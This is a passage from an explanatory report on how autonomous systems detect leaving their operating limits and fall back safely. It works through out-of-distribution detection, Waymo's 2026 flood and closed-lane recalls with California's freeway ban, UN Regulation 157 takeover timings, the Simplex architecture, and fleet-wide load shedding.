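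Both of these checks need somebody to have stated the condition first. Out-of-distribution detection doesn't. It tests whether the current input resembles the data on which developers trained the system. One common method uses the numbers, called features, into which a neural network converts an image. The features of familiar images cluster around typical values, so the detector measures how far a new image is from the centre of the cluster. If the features vary independently, the distance D is given by:

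D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where zᵢ is the new image's value for feature i, μᵢ is the average in the training data and σᵢ is the standard deviation. Suppose there are two features, with averages of 10 and 50 and standard deviations of 2 and 5. An image with values of 16 and 40 is three standard deviations from the first average and two from the second, so D² is 13. If both features follow a normal distribution, only 1% of familiar images have a D² above 9.2. A detector with that threshold would raise an alarm.

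Such a detector can react to something nobody listed, such as the first horse it encounters, but it measures how unfamiliar an input looks, not how dangerous it is. A van with a strange advertisement may set it off, while a dark traffic light may not, because it changes only a few pixels. Unfamiliar inputs can also occur inside the written domain, like the rare European sign that Hodge and colleagues mention. Some conditions, such as every remote assistant being busy, don't change the input at all.

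### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a car is outside its domain for one minute in 10,000. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of those minutes, and also in 1% of the minutes when the car is inside its domain. In a million minutes of driving, the car is outside for 100 minutes, and the detector catches 95 of them. It is inside for the other 999,900 minutes, and the detector gives 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore:

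95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

On average, about one in 100 alarms would be a real exit. The next table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| False alarms per minute inside the domain | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms in the fleet per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 600 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 60 |
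| 0.001% | 90% | 6 |

Raising the detection rate makes little difference by comparison. Even if a detector caught every exit, with a 1% false alarm rate only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm stops the car or sends a question to remote staff, 6,000 false alarms a day are a serious problem. Engineers can reduce them by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more real exits.

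They can also use the detector when an exit is more likely. If a weather alert covers an area where cars are outside their domain for one minute in ten, 91% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A crude regional alert and an unreliable detector can therefore work well together, although each is of limited use alone.

A control room can also compare alarms across the fleet. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any given minute, there will be about ten false alarms a minute on average, with a standard deviation of about three. If 60 cars raise an alarm in the same minute, something has almost certainly happened, even though a single alarm means little. The alert Waymo added after the blackout, for a sudden increase in requests about dark signals, relies on similar reasoning. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which would not be true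 if a software update made every car react to the same new poster.

### Waymo's restrictions in 2026

When cars can't handle a condition, their operator can repair the software or stop sending them where the condition occurs. Waymo tried both in 2026. In California, a robotaxi's domain also requires official permission. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expanded domain for the company in November 2025.

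| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones six times |
| 20 April | An empty car detects deep water on a 40 mph road and drives on at reduced speed |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight more times |
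| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating scope to reduce encounters with freeway closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 18 November | Waymo pauses its San Francisco service because of flooding |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over the closed lanes |

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" when it detects deep water on a faster road. On 20 April, the car detected the water but lacked the right response.

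Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. This interim remedy was meant to keep cars away from roads that might flood, so it did not depend on a car responding correctly to water. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, its cars blocked flooded intersections in San Francisco before the company paused service there. These events don't prove that the April restriction failed, because it applied to higher-speed roads and these cars may have been on slower ones. If so, Waymo had based its new limit on the type of road where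 the first incident happened, and flooded slower streets were still inside the domain.

### Signs, cones and closed lanes

The freeway recalls are a harder test, because cars still entered closed lanes after Waymo changed both the software and the operating scope. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, describes the first two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs marking the closure of ramps to planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. It is unclear from the filing whether this restriction also applied in the Bay Area, where, a month later, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

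Waymo gives two possible reasons for the Bay Area entries. The cars may not have recognised the work zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a car could detect the closure and still drive into it. That resembles the school-bus fault, where a feature for moving the car out of the way overrode a reason to stay where it was.

After the May incidents, Waymo stopped freeway driving again and changed the software. An updated report that NHTSA published in July lists the changes. The cars were to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures to help keep cars out of work zones, and made more remote assistance available for any car that entered one anyway. All the driverless vehicles had the new software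 by 29 June.

The entries resumed in the autumn, when the cars drove through areas that road crews had marked off with cones. Waymo's recall documents for 26E086 list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (cited in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three happened three days after Waymo had changed its operating scope to reduce the cars' exposure to closures (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*).

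By then, regulators were concerned about two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones* (Popa, 2026) quotes the DMV's statement that entries into construction closures had continued "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions". The ban took effect on 11 November but did not become public until 17 November.

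Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* lists Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the areas where its cars had been using freeways. The recall filed on 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo is working on a software remedy, so its cars are staying off all freeways for now.

### Limits that depend on perception

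It is much easier for a car to stay off freeways than to stay out of closed lanes. Freeways are on the map and rarely change, so the car can plan a route around them without having to recognise them. But a road crew can close a lane with cones in a few minutes, and the car must then recognise the cones or be told about the closure in time. Waymo restricted the cars' operation on 6 November but still allowed them on freeways, where their safety depended on recognising lane closures, the ability that had failed.

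Writing "no closed lanes" into the domain therefore makes clear what the car must do, but the car still needs to be able to detect closures. The limit can reduce how often cars meet them, for example by keeping cars away from planned night work. The remaining closures are then mostly ones the operator doesn't know about, and the car has only its own sensors to detect those.

The three entries on 9 November don't show that the narrower scope had no effect. Waymo's cars tend to enter closures in groups, with five entries on one day in April and seven on one day in May, probably because several cars met the same closure. If the eight autumn entries before the change took place on four days out of 37, the chance of at least one day with entries in the next three would be about 29%, even without any change. One such day in three is weak evidence about how much the change reduced the risk, though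 it is good evidence that some risk remained.

Another recall filed the same day concerns manual traffic control, which no map can show. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car apparently acted as if the officer's instruction had ended once the officer was hidden. A domain monitor can make the same mistake. If it registers that a car has left a work zone whenever a lorry hides the cones, the car may speed up among the workers.

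### The case for narrowing the domain

The best argument for restriction is that it is fast. Waymo applied the flood limits to its whole fleet on the day of the incident, while the software for freeway work zones reached the last car six weeks after the May entries. An operator can also restrict its cars before anyone understands the cause of a problem, as Waymo did in May. Taking cars off the road before the storm forecast for 23 November was the same kind of measure, and it did not depend on any car's ability to judge water depth.

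Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane entries. With so few entries, we can rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. We can rule out even less if the entries happened in groups, because several cars passing the same empty stretch of roadworks are not independent tests.

Software repairs have not been clearly more reliable. The work-zone update in June did not prevent the autumn entries. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's earlier repair had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after the company said the repair was in place. An operator who doubts a repair has good reason to keep the restriction as well.

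Restricting where a car can drive has drawbacks besides lost business. Passengers who would have used the freeway may take a longer trip through city streets, where the car meets more pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. Popa reports that Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Nobody has published an estimate of how the freeway ban changes the total risk, which depends on how many freeway passengers switch to streets and how many find another way to travel.

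California will lift its ban only if Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo can collect some of this evidence in its continuing freeway tests, which have specialists behind the wheel. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The closures would have to be of many kinds, because the cars missed ramp signs in Phoenix, drove between cones in the Bay Area and tried to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280.

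## Graceful degradation: what a system does after it leaves its limits

A system that detects it has left its limits still has to respond. Graceful degradation means losing functions in controlled steps instead of all at once. A driverless car might slow down, then end its trip early, then park. In the last step, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre has to be safe wherever the car is and, in a fleet, also when hundreds of cars perform it at the same time.

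### From the limit to a standstill

UN Regulation No. 157 sets timings for this sequence in Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. The first version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023.

| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The system asks the driver to take over |
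| By 4 s | The request becomes more insistent and includes a signal the driver can feel |
| From 10 s | If the driver has not responded, the system may start the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| Until standstill | The car slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately. If the system can foresee the limit, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop the car before reaching it. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the limit, and the car would take about 19 seconds to stop. At 60 km/h, the distance is 201 metres. If the car detects a closure only 100 metres away, it does not have time for this sequence.

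Most drivers in the takeover experiments could brake, steer or press a button within ten seconds, but they needed longer to drive well. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) mentions a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering. A driver can therefore cancel the manoeuvre before being fully in control of the car.

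A wider UN regulation will cover automated driving in general, including vehicles without a driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, allows six months for objections. The rules will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. This timing matches the January 2027 date that a UN official gives in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Other countries, including the United States, take part through a parallel text. Each decides through its own national process how much of that text to adopt, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

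According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new regulation relies less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. Manufacturers will therefore have to justify much of their systems' fallback behavior themselves. The drafts also replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker guarantee.

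Monitoring may miss some unsafe stops. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a working paper on the draft, points out that the draft does not require manufacturers to report when a car reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The drafting group also left remote assistance for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the group's papers.

### Why a fallback has a domain of its own

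An automated car's fallback can fail because the car is somewhere its designers did not plan for. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines a common plan for roadworks. When the car reaches a construction site that it can't handle, a remote operator guides or drives it through, then returns control. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car. The automated system can't be relied on as a backup to stop it properly, because the site is outside its operational design domain (ODD), which is also why it needed the operator's help.

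A second network connection makes this less likely but can't rule it out, since the car's maker doesn't control the phone masts or how busy they are. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that braking in a straight line could be unsafe. In their view, a manoeuvre that takes no account of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well.

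Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a separate onboard fallback system, built for this one purpose, can bring the car to an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. Developers can't guarantee the network, so they would instead have to show through testing that the onboard system can stop the car. This restriction would remove some of the flexibility that makes remote driving attractive. An operator would not be allowed to drive the car through a construction site that is too confusing for the onboard system. The researchers illustrate the idea with an example and have not reported a road trial.

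Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, devote a stage of their guidance to what they call out-of-context operation. Developers describe the conditions outside the system's domain, look for hazards there, and choose a "minimum risk strategy". They must then show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and follows the strategy. In one example, a drone loses contact with its base after a storm blows it out to sea, where landing is not the sensible response it would be over a field.

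Stopping is only one strategy. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep should rise, and a satellite in trouble can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. A car can't change extreme weather, so it needs some other way to reduce the risk.

The guidance also warns against switching back and forth between normal operation and a fallback. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might keep handing control to its crew and taking it back. To avoid this, designers can use different thresholds for leaving and resuming normal operation. A drone built for winds of up to 15 km/h might land at 12 km/h and stay on the ground until the wind drops below 9 km/h.

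Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can examine only the outside conditions they can imagine. This is a good reason to choose a fallback that needs as little as possible from its surroundings.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general design for such fallbacks in the 1990s, called the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

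- A complex controller does the job well, but engineers can't fully verify it. It may use machine learning.
- A simple controller does less, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.
- A switch decides which of them is in control.

The engineers begin with the states that must never occur, such as a robot hitting a wall. They then work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller could still keep the system out of those forbidden states. A robot moving at full speed ten centimetres from a wall is no longer in a recoverable state, even though it has not hit anything yet.

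Several times a second, the switch checks what the complex controller could do before the next check. If the system would still be recoverable in every case, the complex controller stays in control. Otherwise, the simple one takes over. The proof depends only on physical limits, such as how fast the motor can accelerate, so it holds even if the complex controller makes bad decisions.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at v = 2 m/s. The switch checks its position ten times a second and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, so the total delay t can be 0.3 seconds. During the delay, the complex controller may accelerate at a = 1 m/s². The simple controller then brakes at b = 2 m/s². The latest safe distance for switching is:

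d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

This is the gap that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires behind a stationary car. The terms are 0.6, 0.045 and 1.32 metres, which add up to about 1.97 metres, so the switch must act at that distance. By the time the brakes work, the robot is moving at 2.3 m/s and has 1.32 metres left, which is the distance it needs to stop.

The next table shows what happens if the floor is slippery and the robot brakes less strongly than the designers assumed.

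| Actual braking | Switching distance needed | Speed at the wall after switching at 1.97 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 1.97 m | 0 |
| 1.8 m/s² | 2.11 m | 0.73 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 2.41 m | 1.15 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 3.29 m | 1.63 m/s |

If braking is only 10% weaker than assumed, the robot still has almost a third of its speed when it reaches the wall. In general, the fraction of its speed that remains is √(1 − actual braking / assumed braking).

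The designers could assume braking at only 1 m/s² to be safe on wet floors. But a robot at this speed would then switch to its simple controller 3.29 metres from every wall, even on dry floors, and in a narrow building it might rarely use the complex one. The switch and both controllers can also fail from a common cause. If all three use the same laser scanner, and its beam passes through glass, none of them will respond to a glass wall.

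### Evidence from aircraft and drones

In aviation, this kind of design is called run-time assurance, and the standard for it is ASTM F3269. ASTM International published the standard for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour while a complex function is in control, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function if the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Developers can then use software that they could not certify by itself, provided that the monitor, switch and recovery functions are reliable enough for the hazard.

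The F-16 fighter has used a system of this type, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. The software keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up sharply, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It takes over only at the last moment, so that it does not disturb pilots who are flying low on purpose. By 2021, the US Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots in real emergencies, including some who had lost consciousness. The system depends on an accurate map and an aircraft that can still perform the recovery.

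In 2019, Ankush Desai and colleagues tested a similar design for drones in about 100 hours of simulated flight. The simple controllers took over many times and prevented collisions, but some drones still crashed because, the researchers found, the computer had not run the recovery software in time. In the robot example, this would be a delay longer than the 0.3 seconds the designers had allowed.

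### When a whole fleet falls back

Hawkins and colleagues write about individual autonomous systems and do not explicitly cover the added risks of several working together. The Simplex example does not involve those risks either, because the wall stays where it is whatever other robots do. On a road, one car's fallback can leave another car without one. A hard shoulder, for example, may have room for the first ten cars that need it but not for the eleventh. Smith suggests that the resulting jams may be hard to clear if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

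The type of remote help also matters. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, point out that an assistant who only gives advice can help with a traffic problem only after the car has stopped, which may disrupt traffic. A remote driver can take over while the car is moving but needs a better connection. Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, so he has a stake in this comparison. Remote driving also occupies each driver for as long as the car needs driving, so a company running a fleet would need far more staff in a crisis.

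The simplest way for operators to keep a fleet from stopping all at once is to limit the number of cars to what the staff could handle on a bad day. In the queue model of the San Francisco blackout, 70 agents can serve 770 cars without a queue if each request takes 30 seconds, but only 245 if each takes two minutes. A limit of 245 would have kept 584 of the 829 cars idle every day to prepare for a rare event. Justifying any particular limit requires a calculation like this one, and outsiders don't know the real inputs.

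A less demanding approach is to shed load early, giving up part of the service to save the rest. Power grids provide good evidence for it. When the European grid split into three parts in November 2006, the western part was short of power, and automatic switches cut off about 17 gigawatts of demand. Some 15 million households lost power, but the western grid did not collapse, and operators reconnected all three parts within 40 minutes.

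In the queue model with 30-second requests, a robotaxi company would have to withdraw only 59 of its 829 cars to prevent a queue. It would have to act quickly, because a moving car can park itself but a car waiting at a dark signal needs its request answered first. Some passengers would lose their trips, sometimes because of a false alarm. Operators also have to shed the right load. In Spain, disconnecting customers did not lower the voltage.

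When many systems react the same way, staggering their responses spreads the reaction over time. In 2015, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, simulated computers that keep retrying when they compete to update the same data. With 100 computers, adding random delays cut requests by more than half. Germany applied a similar principle when it retrofitted solar inverters to reduce their output gradually or shut off at different points.

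Suppose 100 robotaxis lose their connection at the same moment. If they all stop immediately, they block 100 places. If each instead keeps driving for a random time of up to ten minutes, as long as it can do so safely, about 30 will have stopped when the connection returns after three minutes. But if the connection does not return, all 100 will stop anyway, so staggering the stops only helps if something improves in the meantime. Staggering also leaves some cars driving for longer without anyone to help them, and a car with a serious fault can't wait.

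Designers can also give different units different fallbacks. At a dark signal, half of a fleet might ask for help while the other half turned away from the junction and parked. If one rule turned out badly, it would affect only half the fleet. However, the company would have to develop and test two behaviours, and firefighters would have to learn both. The Space Shuttle had four main computers and a backup whose software came from a different company. NASA never had to use the backup in flight, so the Shuttle's record does not show how well it would have worked. The experiments with separately written programs suggest that such variety helps, though less than designers might hope.

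Finally, an operator can withdraw its fleet before trouble starts, as Waymo did ahead of the storms in November 2026. The cars then need no fallback on the road, but the operator loses a day's business whenever the forecast is wrong, and people lose a means of transport just when they may need one. There is also little evidence that withdrawal helps, because nobody knows how many cars would have got stuck that day. Withdrawal also requires a warning and somewhere to send the cars. In the blackout, Waymo had no warning, and its own facilities lost power.

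### Waymo's changes and California's new rules

After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark blacked-out regions, which mostly help it shed load. It also says it has a team of incident managers on duty around the clock who can call on more than 100 specialists during the most serious incidents. These are the company's own descriptions, and it has not published results from a comparable blackout.

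California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that cover several of the problems from the blackout. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Local emergency officials can declare a temporary exclusion zone. Cars outside may not enter, and cars inside must leave.
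- Companies must direct their fleets to leave the zone within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- First responders must have access to a system for overriding the car and moving it manually.
- The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars operate, when public safety requires it.

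Some of the rules took effect immediately, and others follow in stages.

The 30-second rule addresses the long waits dispatchers had on Waymo's hotline during the blackout. But a quick answer helps only if the person answering can get the car moved.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. Suppose 200 cars have to leave a zone by four streets, and each street lets one car through every eight seconds. The last car gets out after six minutes and 40 seconds, even if nothing else is in the way. A car that is already stuck may not get out at all. The order also has to reach the cars over a network, which a disaster may have damaged. A company could prepare for this by having cars that lose contact leave the area on their own, if they can do so safely.

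Exclusion zones are still an improvement, because they let the people who know where ambulances are headed decide where robotaxis should not go. During the blackout, the city could not do this and had to call the company about individual cars.

### Graceful extensibility

Each of these measures requires someone to anticipate the problem at least roughly. David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people and machines handle surprises, is interested in what happens when nobody has. He uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to find additional capacity when events push it to its boundary, whereas graceful degradation means giving up functions in a controlled way.

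In Woods's 2018 theory, every team or machine has a limited capacity to respond to further demands. As it uses up that capacity, it approaches saturation, the point at which it can't respond to anything more. None can have enough capacity for every surprise, so each must be able to get help from others before it reaches that point.

The UK air traffic control failure fits this description well. Staff extended the system's capacity by entering flight plans by hand, but they were far too slow to keep up. The supplier knew how to solve the problem, but the engineers took hours to contact it, so its help came late.

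Critics object that graceful extensibility is hard to measure because it has no obvious unit and can be observed only when a surprise occurs. If people explain every good recovery by high extensibility and every bad one by low extensibility, the concept predicts nothing. Much of the evidence comes from case studies, which show that people and organisations can adapt beyond their usual limits but not how far a particular one will adapt next time.

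Some parts of graceful degradation can be measured. Suppose two control rooms handle requests that each take an agent 30 seconds. The first has 70 agents and can't add more. The second has 60, but can double that number within ten minutes by calling on trained staff from other departments. On a normal day, the first looks better because it can answer 140 requests a minute and the second only 120. Then 200 requests a minute arrive for half an hour. The first room ends with 1,800 requests waiting. The second falls behind by 800 in the first ten minutes, then answers 240 a minute and clears its backlog by the end of the half hour.

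An unannounced exercise would show whether the extra staff arrive within ten minutes. San Francisco has asked for similar emergency exercises. But calling in those staff would then be part of the plan, so the exercise can't show how the control room would cope with a surprise that extra staff could not solve.
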